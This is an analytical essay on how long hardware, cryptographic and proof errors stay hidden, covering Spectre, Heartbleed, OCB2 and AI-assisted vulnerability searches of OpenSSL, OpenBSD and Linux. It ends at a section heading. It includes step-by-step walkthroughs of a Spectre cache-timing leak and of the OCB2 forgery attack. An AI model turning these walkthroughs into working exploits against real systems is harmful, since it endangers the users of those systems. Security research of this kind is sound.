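Processors often reach a branch in a program before they have the data that decides which way it goes. To save time, they predict the outcome, work ahead and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded results never reach the program. But as *Transient execution CPU vulnerability* explains, the discarded work can change what is in the cache, and an attacker can detect this by timing later operations.

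Suppose a program keeps a password in memory and also lets outsiders look up items in a harmless list. Before each lookup it checks that the requested position is inside the list. A Spectre attack on this program could go as follows:

1. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position far outside the list, where the password is stored. The processor works ahead and reads one byte of it, say 83.
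3. Still working ahead, it uses this number to choose which of 256 places in memory to load, and so brings place 83 into the cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results, but place 83 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 places. The fastest is number 83, which reveals the byte.

Meltdown is more direct. The attacker's own program tries to read the operating system's memory, and the processor passes the value to the next few instructions before it blocks the read.

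According to the first public reports of Meltdown and Spectre, in January 2018, nearly all Intel processors since 1995 were at risk. In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, Schneier (2018) was surprised that nobody had noticed the flaws sooner, but not that designers had made insecure chips for two decades. He thought the designers were focused on speed and lacked the expertise to find such flaws, while the people who had it were busy with ordinary software. If he is right, the flaws went unnoticed mainly because hardly anyone was looking, so two decades without a discovery were weak evidence that the chips were secure.

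There were warnings before Spectre. *The microarchitectures that I saw*, a conference talk about debates at Intel, describes a 2007 attack, *Predicting secret keys via branch prediction*. According to the talk, such leaks then came to be regarded as a problem for software. Intel's management later approved a search for them, but reversed the decision after a senior security expert saw no return on the investment. The 2007 attack was narrower than Spectre, so it doesn't count as Spectre's discovery, but following it up might have exposed Spectre years earlier.

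### Chips that met their specification

Intel's manuals specify what the registers and memory must contain after each instruction. Meltdown and Spectre leave those contents correct but leak information through timing, which the specification did not cover. Intel defines errata as design defects or errors that may cause a product to "deviate from published specifications". Spectre is not an erratum by that definition, so errata lists tend to leave out the kind of fault that stayed hidden longest in the table above. A flawless proof that the chip matched its manual would also have succeeded despite Spectre. IronFleet's specification had a similar gap, but its developers knew about it.

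This case is also harder to classify as a latent error or as obsolescence. The chips computed what the manual describes, in 1995 and afterwards, but the claim that one program cannot read another's memory was false from the start, so that error was latent. However, in 1995 a typical home computer ran only programs that its owner had installed. By 2018, browsers ran code from any website, and cloud companies ran strangers' programs side by side on one chip. A 1995 judgement that timing leaks did not matter for a home computer may therefore have been right at the time, but it later went out of date.

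Changing the specification has proved difficult. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues write in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) that processors' isolation mechanisms still typically overlook such leaks, so software makers have to add new patches as new attacks appear. In *OevIT Vorstudien Los 2 Hardware* (2026), Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues analyse common hardware weaknesses to work out what a security proof should cover. That should help against known types of leak, but a list of past weaknesses may omit a new type, as the manuals omitted this one.

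### Old faults found since 2024

Branch Privilege Injection exploits the same kind of prediction. Braun reports in *Systemic Weakness CPU Security Vulnerabilities* that researchers at ETH Zurich had found it by September 2024 and that it affects all Intel processors from 2018 onwards. Kaveh Razavi, who heads the research group, explains in ETH Board's *ETH Zurich researchers discover new security vulnerability in Intel processors* that an attacker could use it to read everything another user of the same processor had in memory.

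The first affected chips went on sale in 2018, the year Spectre became public, and the fault still went unnoticed for about six years, even though many researchers were by then examining that part of the processor. Six years is much less than 22, but the comparison is skewed because a fault from 2018 cannot yet have gone unnoticed for two decades.

In another case, how long the fault stayed hidden depends on the starting date. The Hacker News reported a fault in AMD's processors from Zen 1, which went on sale in 2017, to Zen 5. It lets a malicious cloud operator change the stack pointer, a register that programs use to keep track of their data, inside a customer's protected virtual machine. The fault's catalogue number, CVE-2025-29943, dates from 2025, about eight years after the first affected chips went on sale. But AMD introduced the protection that the fault defeats only in 2021, with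 Zen 3, so for customers who relied on that protection, the fault was hidden for about four years.

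## How long do faults last in cryptographic code and its security proofs?

Few programs attract as much hostile attention as cryptographic libraries, which encrypt data and check signatures for other software. OpenSSL, the most widely used, dates from 1998 and runs on a large share of the world's web servers. Anyone can read its source code, and finding a serious fault can earn a researcher recognition or let a spy read other people's traffic. If age, heavy use and close reading expose errors, few should last long in OpenSSL. But a spy who finds one has good reason to keep it secret, so someone may know of a fault long before it becomes public.

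A fault can lie in a cryptographic algorithm, in the mathematical proof that the algorithm resists attack, or in the code, even when the algorithm and its proof are sound. In 2004, for example, Xiaoyun Wang's team exposed a weakness in the MD5 algorithm by producing different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, 12 years after MD5 was published. The encryption method OCB should protect a whole message, but a coding fault in one of OpenSSL's routines for it could leave the last 1 to 15 bytes readable and open to tampering, according to Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*.

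### Dating a fault from its fix

Linux developers use a "Fixes:" tag to record which change caused a bug, but most projects keep no such record. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, therefore had to estimate when each vulnerability was introduced. They collected 5,914 catalogued vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) from 11 open-source projects and identified the commits that fixed them. For each fix, a program looked up when developers had last changed the lines that the fix removed and the lines next to those it added. It then averaged these dates, weighting each commit by how many of the lines it accounted for. If three lines date from 2010 and one from 2014, the estimate is 2011.

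The researchers tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced. The estimated hiding times were 117 days too long on average, and individual estimates were often wrong by two years or more. The errors largely cancel over many faults, so the mean of 100 estimates should be within about six months of the true mean. All the test cases came from Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server (httpd), so nobody knows how accurate the method is for OpenSSL.

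| Project | Mean time to fix (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Qemu | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Apache httpd | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Postgres | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All vulnerabilities | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The kernel's mean is more than twice the 2.1 years that Qu found. Qu counted every tagged bug, including many that developers fixed before a release. Such bugs rarely enter the vulnerability catalogue.

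Taken together, the times fit an exponential distribution well up to about 5,000 days. After *t* days, the share of faults that developers have not yet fixed is

*e*<sup>−*t*/1501</sup>.

This curve would arise if every fault were equally likely to be found on any given day, however old it was. Each fault would have about a 22% chance of being found in a year, and half would be found within 2.8 years. This is more hopeful than Shape of Code's data on Linux, where the easy bugs are found first and the harder ones remain. But the curve describes only the faults that people found, so there could be others that are much harder to find.

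OpenSSL does not fit the curve well either. In an exponential distribution the median is 69% of the mean, but in OpenSSL it is 96%. If the discovery rate were constant and the mean were the same, people would have found more of OpenSSL's faults early.

The mean hiding time also rose by about 43 days a year, counting faults by the year they were fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that faults were getting older because the code was than that developers were clearing a backlog of old faults, since the curve kept its shape as the mean grew. They found no significant difference in hiding time between kinds of fault within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. In the Linux kernel, faults involving simultaneous operations lasted 5.2 years, against 4.2 for failures to check input, a much smaller gap than between Qu's race conditions and other bugs. Hiding times for memory faults in Linux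 did not fall relative to those for other faults after 2016, when automated testing with random inputs became common.

### From first release to patch

*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied 312 vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries that entered the public catalogue between 2010 and 2020. It measured the time from the first affected release to the release with the fix. Only three of the libraries had good enough records of affected versions for this.

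| Library | Vulnerabilities | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 143 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| GnuTLS | 22 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Mozilla NSS | 36 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| All three, as published | 201 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The three libraries' means imply an overall mean of 6.3 years, but the paper reports 5.1. An OpenSSL mean of about 4.5 years would remove the discrepancy and fit the paper's remark that the averages are only slightly above the medians. The medians are safer to use, although the researchers had to estimate by hand which versions of Mozilla NSS were affected.

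For OpenSSL, this median is nearly three years shorter than the one from Alexopoulos and colleagues. Part of the reason is that they count from when a developer writes the faulty code, which can be long before its release. Their method may also date a fault too early if the mistake is a missing check next to much older lines. Both studies can reasonably be summarized as finding that faults typically stay hidden for four to seven years.

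Only 27% of the vulnerabilities were cryptographic, such as weak encryption or poor handling of keys. Another 37% were memory errors, which can occur in any program written in C. Among the most severe vulnerabilities, the cryptographic share was between 4% and 11%, depending on the scoring system. The revised study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), attributes 27.5% to cryptographic design and implementation and another 19.4% to side channels, which are leaks through timing and similar effects. In the libraries written in C and C++, memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the vulnerabilities. Specialist knowledge of cryptography would therefore not have prevented most of these faults.

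Writing more code creates more chances to make mistakes. The 2021 study found between 0.8 and 1.8 vulnerabilities per thousand lines added in four OpenSSL releases. It reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between the number of lines and vulnerabilities, but the figures in its table give 0.4, and four releases are too few for either correlation to show much.

Two copies of OpenSSL provide better evidence. In 2014, the OpenBSD project cut OpenSSL's code by 22% to make LibreSSL, and Google cut it by 70% to make BoringSSL. At the time, the code contained at least 59 vulnerabilities that nobody had yet reported. LibreSSL's cuts removed 15 of them (25%) and BoringSSL's removed 24 (41%). BoringSSL lost a smaller share of vulnerabilities than of code, possibly because researchers look hardest at the parts that everyone uses.

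### Heartbleed and the Debian keys

The discovery of Heartbleed prompted both copies. OpenSSL let a client check that a connection was still alive by sending a short text, with its length, for the server to repeat. The server did not compare the stated length with the real one. A client could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back the letter and whatever came next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or private keys. Up to 66% of websites were vulnerable when the fault became public on 7 April 2014, according to Blessing and colleagues. The fault was introduced in version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012, so it lasted 2.1 years in released code. Clients that stated the true length always received the right answer, and attacks left no trace in a server's ordinary logs.

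The Debian fault arose in September 2006, when a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, changed Debian's copy of OpenSSL to silence warnings from a tool that looks for memory errors. OpenSSL's own source code did not have the fault. The change cut off nearly all the unpredictable data that fed the random-number generator. Only the running process's ID number still varied, and it had at most 32,768 values. An attacker could therefore list every key that a given kind of machine might produce.

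Debian announced the fault in May 2008, 20 months after introducing it. The change was only in Debian's version of OpenSSL, so OpenSSL's developers could have read their own code for years without seeing it, whereas anyone reading that code carefully could have spotted Heartbleed. Testing the keys one at a time would not have revealed the fault, because each key worked and looked random. The simplest outward sign was that different machines sometimes generated the same key.

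### What AI found in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published twelve vulnerabilities, all reported by the security company AISLE, which had searched the code with an AI system. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's claim that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities given catalogue numbers in 2025. AISLE sells such searches, so it has an interest in these counts, but OpenSSL's advisory confirms that the company reported all twelve.

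The advisory also gives the dates of the reports, so we can measure how long faults stayed hidden before they were discovered. One fault was fixed four and a half months after it was reported, which is short compared with how long most of the twelve had been in the code.

| Fault | Present since | Age when reported |
|---|---|---|
| A signing command ignores everything after the first 16 megabytes of a file | Version 3.5, April 2025 | 8 months |
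| A server or client can crash when asked about an unknown cipher | Version 3.2, November 2023 | 2 years |
| An encrypted message can overwrite memory, possibly letting an attacker run code | Version 3.0, September 2021 | 4 years |
| Three minor memory faults | 1998 to 2000 | 25 to 27 years |

The ages of the three oldest faults come from Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. One of them, in the code that checks a type of signed message, reportedly came from SSLeay, the earlier library on which OpenSSL is based. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) contradicts this, listing the fault as introduced after Google copied OpenSSL's code in 2014, which would make it less than 12 years old. BoringSSL's developers say that in 2014 they removed the code containing the other two faults, which is consistent with Fort's dates.

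Those two faults were therefore about 20 years old in 2020, the last year that Blessing and colleagues covered. Neither their study nor the one by Alexopoulos and colleagues could include them. Qu calls this bias right-censoring, and these two faults are among the missing cases. If even a few percent of OpenSSL's faults last 25 years, the published means are too low.

The list also supports the finding about code size. None of the twelve faults affected BoringSSL, because Google had either removed the relevant code or never adopted it. Most of the faults were in features that few people use, such as reading files that store private keys. Nearly all were outside the FIPS module, the part of OpenSSL that carries a government certificate with an expiry date. The search found relatively few faults in the core code that millions of servers run every day.

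Of seven more vulnerabilities published in April 2026, AISLE reported five. Anthropic independently found one of those five, 63 days after AISLE reported it. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* reports that OpenSSL fixed 18 more in June. A researcher working with Claude found the worst of them, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists four finders for another. When several groups find the same fault within months, after it went unnoticed for years, the likely reason is that they now have similar tools. An attacker with those tools could find it too.

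stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library* lists 68 OpenSSL vulnerabilities for 2026 up to 10 November, compared with 18 in 2025 and between 3 and 23 in each of the six years before that. As with Lean's kernel, most of the increase must come from better searching. But some of the faults were new, such as a crash bug published in September that affected only version 4.0, which was a few months old.

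Faults also cluster. NVD's *CVE-2026-45446* (2026) describes a mistake in OpenSSL's code for two encryption methods, AES-SIV and AES-GCM-SIV. The mistake let an attacker forge some messages with no encrypted content. OpenSSL fixed it in June, then in November disclosed two more faults in its AES-GCM-SIV code that could also allow forgery. Faults clustered in Rocq's template polymorphism as well.

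### Verified cryptographic libraries

HACL\*, whose code Firefox has used since 2017, is a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs. The proofs show that its code computes what each algorithm's specification requires, makes no memory errors, and does not let secret values affect which instructions run or which memory addresses it uses. The last property guards against many timing leaks. Code proved to match its specification could not have left the end of an OCB message unencrypted.

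Libraries of this kind mainly cover the algorithms, but most of OpenSSL's January faults were in code that reads files and messages. Replacing only the algorithms with verified versions would have left those faults in place.

Unproved code can also cause faults in a verified library. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a newer library with verified parts, produced wrong keys and signatures on some 64-bit Arm machines. The mistake was in unproved code that stood in for a processor instruction. CompCert and seL4 also had faults in unproved code, but there are too few dated cases to estimate how long such faults usually last.

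### What a security proof shows

The proofs for HACL\* show that code follows an algorithm, while a *security proof* is about the algorithm itself. It is usually a *reduction*. Suppose a designer builds an encryption method from AES, the standard cipher, and claims that nobody can forge a message. To support the claim, the designer describes a procedure that would turn any successful forger into a program that breaks AES. Cryptographers have tried to break AES for more than 25 years without success, so a successful forger is unlikely to exist.

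The conclusion depends on AES being secure, which nobody has proved. It covers only attacks that fit the definition of a forger, and that definition usually leaves out timing leaks. It also depends on every step of the reduction being correct. People normally write and check these proofs by hand, so the proofs can contain the same kinds of mistake as other mathematics.

### How OCB2 failed

Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu described a short attack that lets an attacker forge a message after seeing just one suitable encrypted message.

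OCB2 splits a message into blocks of 128 bits and adds a *tag*, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. Write *E* for the cipher with its secret key, and ⊕ for combining two blocks bit by bit, so that equal blocks cancel out. For each message, OCB2 derives a secret block *L* from a number that the sender uses only once. It then mixes in 2*L* at the first position and 4*L* at the second. These multiples follow a special arithmetic in which 6*L* = 4*L* ⊕ 2*L*. Let *n* be the number 128, the length of a full block, written as a block. A message of two full blocks, *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub>, becomes

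*C*<sub>1</sub> = 2*L* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *M*<sub>1</sub>) and *C*<sub>2</sub> = *M*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *E*(4*L* ⊕ *n*).

If a message has only one block, the recipient decrypts its ciphertext *C* as *M* = *C* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *n*) and expects the tag *E*(6*L* ⊕ *M*). The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is *n* and whose second block the attacker knows. Then *C*<sub>1</sub> = 2*L* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *n*), and *C*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *M*<sub>2</sub> gives the attacker *E*(4*L* ⊕ *n*).
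2. The attacker sends the recipient the single block *C*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *n*, with the same one-time number. The recipient decrypts it as *C*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *n* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *n*), which equals 2*L* ⊕ *n*.
3. The right tag for this message is *E*(6*L* ⊕ 2*L* ⊕ *n*). Since 6*L* ⊕ 2*L* = 4*L*, this is *E*(4*L* ⊕ *n*), the value from step 1. The attacker attaches it, and the recipient accepts the message.

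The attacker never learns the key and does not need to break AES. The attacker can't choose the message this first attack produces, but later versions could forge chosen messages and decrypt other people's messages.

Rogaway had proved that a building block of OCB2 was secure if no multiple of *L* was applied before the cipher only in one place and both before and after it in another. Honest senders always meet this condition. The attack violates it because the sender applies 2*L* before and after the cipher in the first block, while the recipient of the forged message applies it only before. The proof for OCB2 relied on the building block's security but did not show that forged messages also met the condition.

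The mistake in OCB2 lasted 14 years, nine of them in a published standard. Cryptographers studied OCB2 during that time, but most trusted the proof. Testing random messages would not have exposed the problem, since the chance that the first block equals *n* is one in 2<sup>128</sup>. The earlier OCB1 and the later OCB3 are not open to this attack.

### Other proofs that failed

Bernstein lists several more errors in cryptographic proofs. As with his cases from pure mathematics, each interval ends with a published report of the error, which may not have been the first.

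| Proof | Published | Error reported | Years | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurosawa and Ogata | 1999 | 2008 | 9 | Bernstein |
| Galbraith, Malone-Lee and Smart | 2002 | 2015 | 13 | Bernstein |
| Dent | 2003 | 2005 | 2 | Dent |
| Rogaway (OCB2) | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | Inoue and Minematsu |
| McGrew and Fluhrer (XCB) | 2007 | 2024 | 17 | Two separate teams |
| Hofheinz, Hövelmanns and Kiltz | 2017 | 2018 | 1 | Bernstein and Persichetti |

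The median is 11 years, close to the 12 years for the mathematical proofs. Bernstein helped find three of the six errors, so the list partly reflects which papers he read.

XCB is a method for encrypting disks. Problems with its proof went unreported for 17 years, until two teams published them on 29 September and 3 October 2024 and showed that XCB did not have the security its designers had claimed. The 2002 proof by Galbraith and colleagues, which compared an attack on one user's signatures with an attack on many users at once, also contained an error, but this one left a gap in the argument without giving anyone a way to forge signatures. A wrong proof therefore gives users less reason to trust a system, but they can't tell whether the system is broken until someone finds an attack or a better proof.

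Since 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued that cryptographers put too much faith in these proofs. Their 2019 survey, which Bernstein includes in his list, collects many flawed proofs, as well as correct theorems that people read too much into. For example, a reduction may show only that breaking a signature method is at most a billion times easier than solving some hard problem. If that problem takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the method takes about 2<sup>98</sup>, because a billion is roughly 2<sup>30</sup>. A designer who ignores this may choose keys that are too short for the proof to guarantee much security.

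Oded Goldreich, a founder of modern theoretical cryptography, replied in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood the purpose of this research. Defenders of security proofs argue that designers can't foresee every attack, so resistance to known attacks is a poor substitute for a proof. A proof also forces its author to write down assumptions that others can check. OCB2's proof gave users false confidence for 14 years, but it also helped Inoue and Minematsu trace the failure to one condition, which explained why the attack did not carry over to OCB1 and OCB3.

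## What brings hidden errors to light, and has AI made it faster?

Two memory faults stayed in OpenSSL for more than 25 years, despite the attention that followed Heartbleed, until a company found them by searching the code with AI. The code's age was little indication of how well anyone had checked those parts of it. In the cases so far, people have exposed errors in four ways.

| Route to discovery | Example | Possible measure of effort |
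|---|---|---|
| Failure in use | Nicely's wrong result on a Pentium | Hours of use under varied conditions |
| Rereading by someone who builds on the work | Voevodsky's lectures on his own paper | Number of careful readers, or their hours |
| Independent reconstruction | Axiom's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups | Share of the work rebuilt step by step |
| Deliberate search | AISLE's search of OpenSSL | Test runs, money, or text that a model generates |

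Use exposes an error only if something visibly goes wrong, which is why millions of Pentium owners noticed nothing. People who build on a proof or program reread only the parts they need. Someone who reconstructs one must work out every step again, including the familiar ones that readers skip, but may take a different path and never encounter the error. A deliberate search can cover features that hardly anyone uses, where most of OpenSSL's January faults were.

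Qu found that Linux bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when their own author fixed them and 2.59 years when someone else did. Authors know what their code is supposed to do, so they may well be better at spotting mistakes in it. But they are also most likely to be working on the code in the first few months, so some of this gap would appear even if they were no better at spotting mistakes.

### Search effort as a clock

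A proof that nobody reads for 30 years has had less testing than a program that fifty people attack for a month. Suppose one hour of careful searching has a chance *p* of exposing a particular error. After *E* hours, the chance that the error is still hidden is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*E*</sup>.

Suppose *p*, the chance that an hour of search finds a given error, is one in a thousand. If a referee spent 20 hours on a proof and nobody has opened it since, an error in it has a 98% chance of still being hidden after 30 years. If fifty attackers each spend 160 hours searching a program, 8,000 hours in total, a similar error has about a 0.03% chance of staying hidden. Hours of search are therefore a better guide than years to whether an error is still hidden.

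The Linux figures fit this idea. Bugs lasted 4.2 years on average in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and industrial machines, and 1.1 years in BPF, a part of the kernel that has its own automated testing. Qu attributes the difference to testing, although BPF's code is also younger and has had less time to accumulate old bugs. OpenSSL is a clearer case because the effort changed suddenly. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that after Heartbleed, OpenSSL's developers tripled the number of changes they made each month, and that by the end of 2016 people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The paper concludes that a short list of known faults may only mean that a project makes little effort to find them.

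Hardly anyone records the effort spent looking for errors. Ozment and Schechter pointed out in *Milk or Wine* (2006) that vulnerability reports do not state how many people examined the software, for how long or with what skill. Schechter had earlier proposed measuring effort in money, through a market in unreported faults, where the price of a fault would approximate the cost of finding it. The effort is easier to measure in AI searches, since the operator can log every run, its cost and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

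None of these units is constant, however. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran several of its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Two models from early 2026 each produced between 250 and 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, while their successor, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 595, more than twice as many per run.

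Token counts have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) set seven models to search the compiled code of the Windows kernel. Only one model recognised a particular previously unknown fault, although early in their search the other six had all inspected the function where it originated. A record of search effort should therefore also include who or what searched and the method used.

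### Do errors run out?

If finding and fixing errors significantly reduces the number left, the same effort should find fewer each year. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested this on four operating systems and could not confirm it. The reporting rate fell only for Red Hat 6.2, where other explanations were possible. For the other three, the data were consistent with a constant rate over long periods. If he was right, the faults already fixed were a small part of those present, and fixing them had made the software little safer.

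Ozment and Schechter suspected that the trouble lay in his data, which did not reliably record when a fault had first appeared. They traced 140 vulnerabilities by hand through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of these, 87 were already in the May 1998 version, the first one studied. Over the next seven and a half years, reports of these old faults fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

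Half of the 87 faults took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven statistical models to the intervals between reports. Only one fitted acceptably, and it implied that 68% of the old faults had been found, leaving about 40. They warn that they often had to count several faults fixed together as one, which may exaggerate the decline in reports. They also could not measure effort, so the decline could partly mean that fewer people were still looking at old code.

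Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities. Of these, 114 were found after the first study ended, or roughly 8 a year, compared with 20 a year before. Half of the vulnerabilities lasted more than 16 months and a tenth lasted more than 7.3 years. They also collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from nine years, which had a median lifetime of 10 months.

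The fall in yearly reports is better evidence that faults were running out than the measure Shi and colleagues rely on. For each month, they counted the faults then in the code that were later fixed, up to 2020. This count leaves out faults that were still unfixed in 2020, so it has to approach zero at the end of the record, whatever condition the code is in. They acknowledge that the latest values are probably too low, but the values for several years before that are also too low, since a tenth of the faults lasted more than seven years. They also found no steady improvement in newly written code, so developers kept adding faults while old ones were being fixed.

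In some programs, the rate of discovery rises at first. Clark, Frei and colleagues studied 700 releases of 38 widely used programs in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010). In 62% of the releases, the wait from release to the first published vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. With a constant discovery rate, this should happen in about half of the releases. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days. Of these first vulnerabilities, 77% also affected earlier versions, so most were not easy new mistakes.

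Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet start to attackers needing time to learn a new release, and say that their first success helps them find more. The effect depends on how one counts vulnerabilities that were already public when the release came out, which make up about a fifth of first vulnerabilities. If the wait for these is set to zero, the median falls to 83 days and the typical first wait is no longer than the second. Even so, nothing suggests that discovery was fastest just after release, when there should have been the most errors to find.

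There is no general trend across software either. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* describes strong rises in some projects and strong falls in others. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, report that the number of people who fixed vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This would be expected if effort determined the number of fixes, but a project may also assign more people because more reports arrive. OpenBSD remains the best evidence that errors run out, but it may have run out only of the errors that people could find with the methods of the time.

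### What AI search found in widely used software

In April 2026 Anthropic described a month of searching for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. In each run, the researchers gave the model a copy of a program and essentially told it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same fault hundreds of times, they assigned each run a different file. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting fault, and the researchers started with the highest-rated files. A final run checked whether each reported fault was real and important.

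The oldest fault was in OpenBSD, which had seemed to be running out of them. It had been there for 27 years, since 1998, so it was present for all or nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The fault depended on two mistakes. One was a missing check that did no harm by itself, and the other mattered only in a situation that looked impossible but that the missing check made possible. Someone reading the code who noticed only one of them could reasonably have ignored it.

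The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old fault cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The cost of the whole search is the fairer measure of effort, and it is low enough that lack of money can hardly explain why an important program goes unsearched.

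Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that plays and converts video, cost about $10,000 and found a fault that years of *fuzzing* had missed. In fuzzing, a program feeds the software millions of randomly altered files and watches for crashes. The fault is triggered only by a video frame with more than 65,000 separate sections, and real frames have a handful. Its age depends on the definition, as it did for the bug in ethtool. It was hidden for 23 years counting from 2003, when a developer made the underlying mistake, or 16 years counting from 2010, when someone reorganised the code and the mistake became a vulnerability.

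These are chosen examples. Anthropic wrote that many of its findings were ten or twenty years old, but more than 99% of them were still unpatched in April, so it gave no list from which anyone could calculate a typical age. The reports on Linux are selective in the same way:

- Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find a fault that had gone undiscovered for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.
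- A fault called GhostLock dated from 2011, as the title of Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* indicates.
- Another, Copy Fail, dated from 2017, according to *A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years*.

A nine-month-old fault would not have made the news, so the average of such cases means nothing.

*SoK*, a 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST and several universities, provides the counts that these stories lack. The researchers judge that AI agents could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help by October 2025. Google's agent Big Sleep reported its first previously unknown faults in 2024. Two years later, its public list had 87 reports, and developers had fixed 82 of them. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities across all software gained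 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

The survey also found that monthly reports of serious vulnerabilities at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025, depending on the kind of software. Most of this increase came from the general rise in reports. Among vulnerabilities of known age, the share that were at least ten years old grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most entries on the Linux kernel but for only 2 to 3% of the others. Few entries name the tool that made the discovery, so they can't be used to work out how old AI-found vulnerabilities are as a group.

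The number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed per Linux release had stayed near 500 for several years. It passed 1,500 with version 7.2, according to TechSpot (2026), and AI tools caught most of the recent ones. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* points out that people are finding more faults, which does not mean the kernel contains more.

Lbath and colleagues have so far seen no sign that hidden errors are running out in the software they could date, although some forecasters expect the surge in discoveries to end once AI has searched the existing code. The Windows experiment suggests that such a search by today's models would miss many errors. The seven models found 70 distinct defects, but only 16 of these were found by more than one model. Of 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed over the following nine months, the models had found 58, or about a quarter.

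### Why better search first makes errors look older

When people begin to search better, recorded hiding times rise before they fall. The imaginary program from the first section, whose developers fix 80 of each year's 100 bugs at once and 20 after ten years, shows why. Its bugs stay hidden for two years on average, but at any moment it contains 200 hidden bugs with an average age of five years.

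Suppose a new tool finds all 200 hidden bugs at the start of a year and every new bug as soon as it appears. The 300 bugs fixed that year had stayed hidden for an average of 3.3 years, even though bugs in the program now have less chance than ever of staying hidden. The next year, the average drops to zero. Someone looking only at the first year would wrongly conclude that errors had started to stay hidden longer.

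Real searches find old errors gradually and miss some, so the rise may last for years. The growing share of old faults in 2026 suggests that it is still under way in widely used software. Grouping bugs by the year developers introduced them avoids the rise, but makes the newest groups look too good because some of their bugs have not been found yet (right-censoring).

Slow repairs will make it even harder to tell when errors were found, because most records use the date of the fix. By November 2026, software maintainers had fixed the bugs in 5% of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly. For operating-system kernels, the main difficulty is now clearing the backlog of bugs rather than finding them, according to *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026).

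Publication can lag even further behind. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,951 vulnerabilities that had left some trace on the code-sharing site GitHub before their official publication. For 15.4% of them, the first trace appeared more than a year before publication. In a sample of 94 of these slow cases, developers typically had a patch within 9 days, but publication took a median of 619 days.

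### Are the old base rates now too long?

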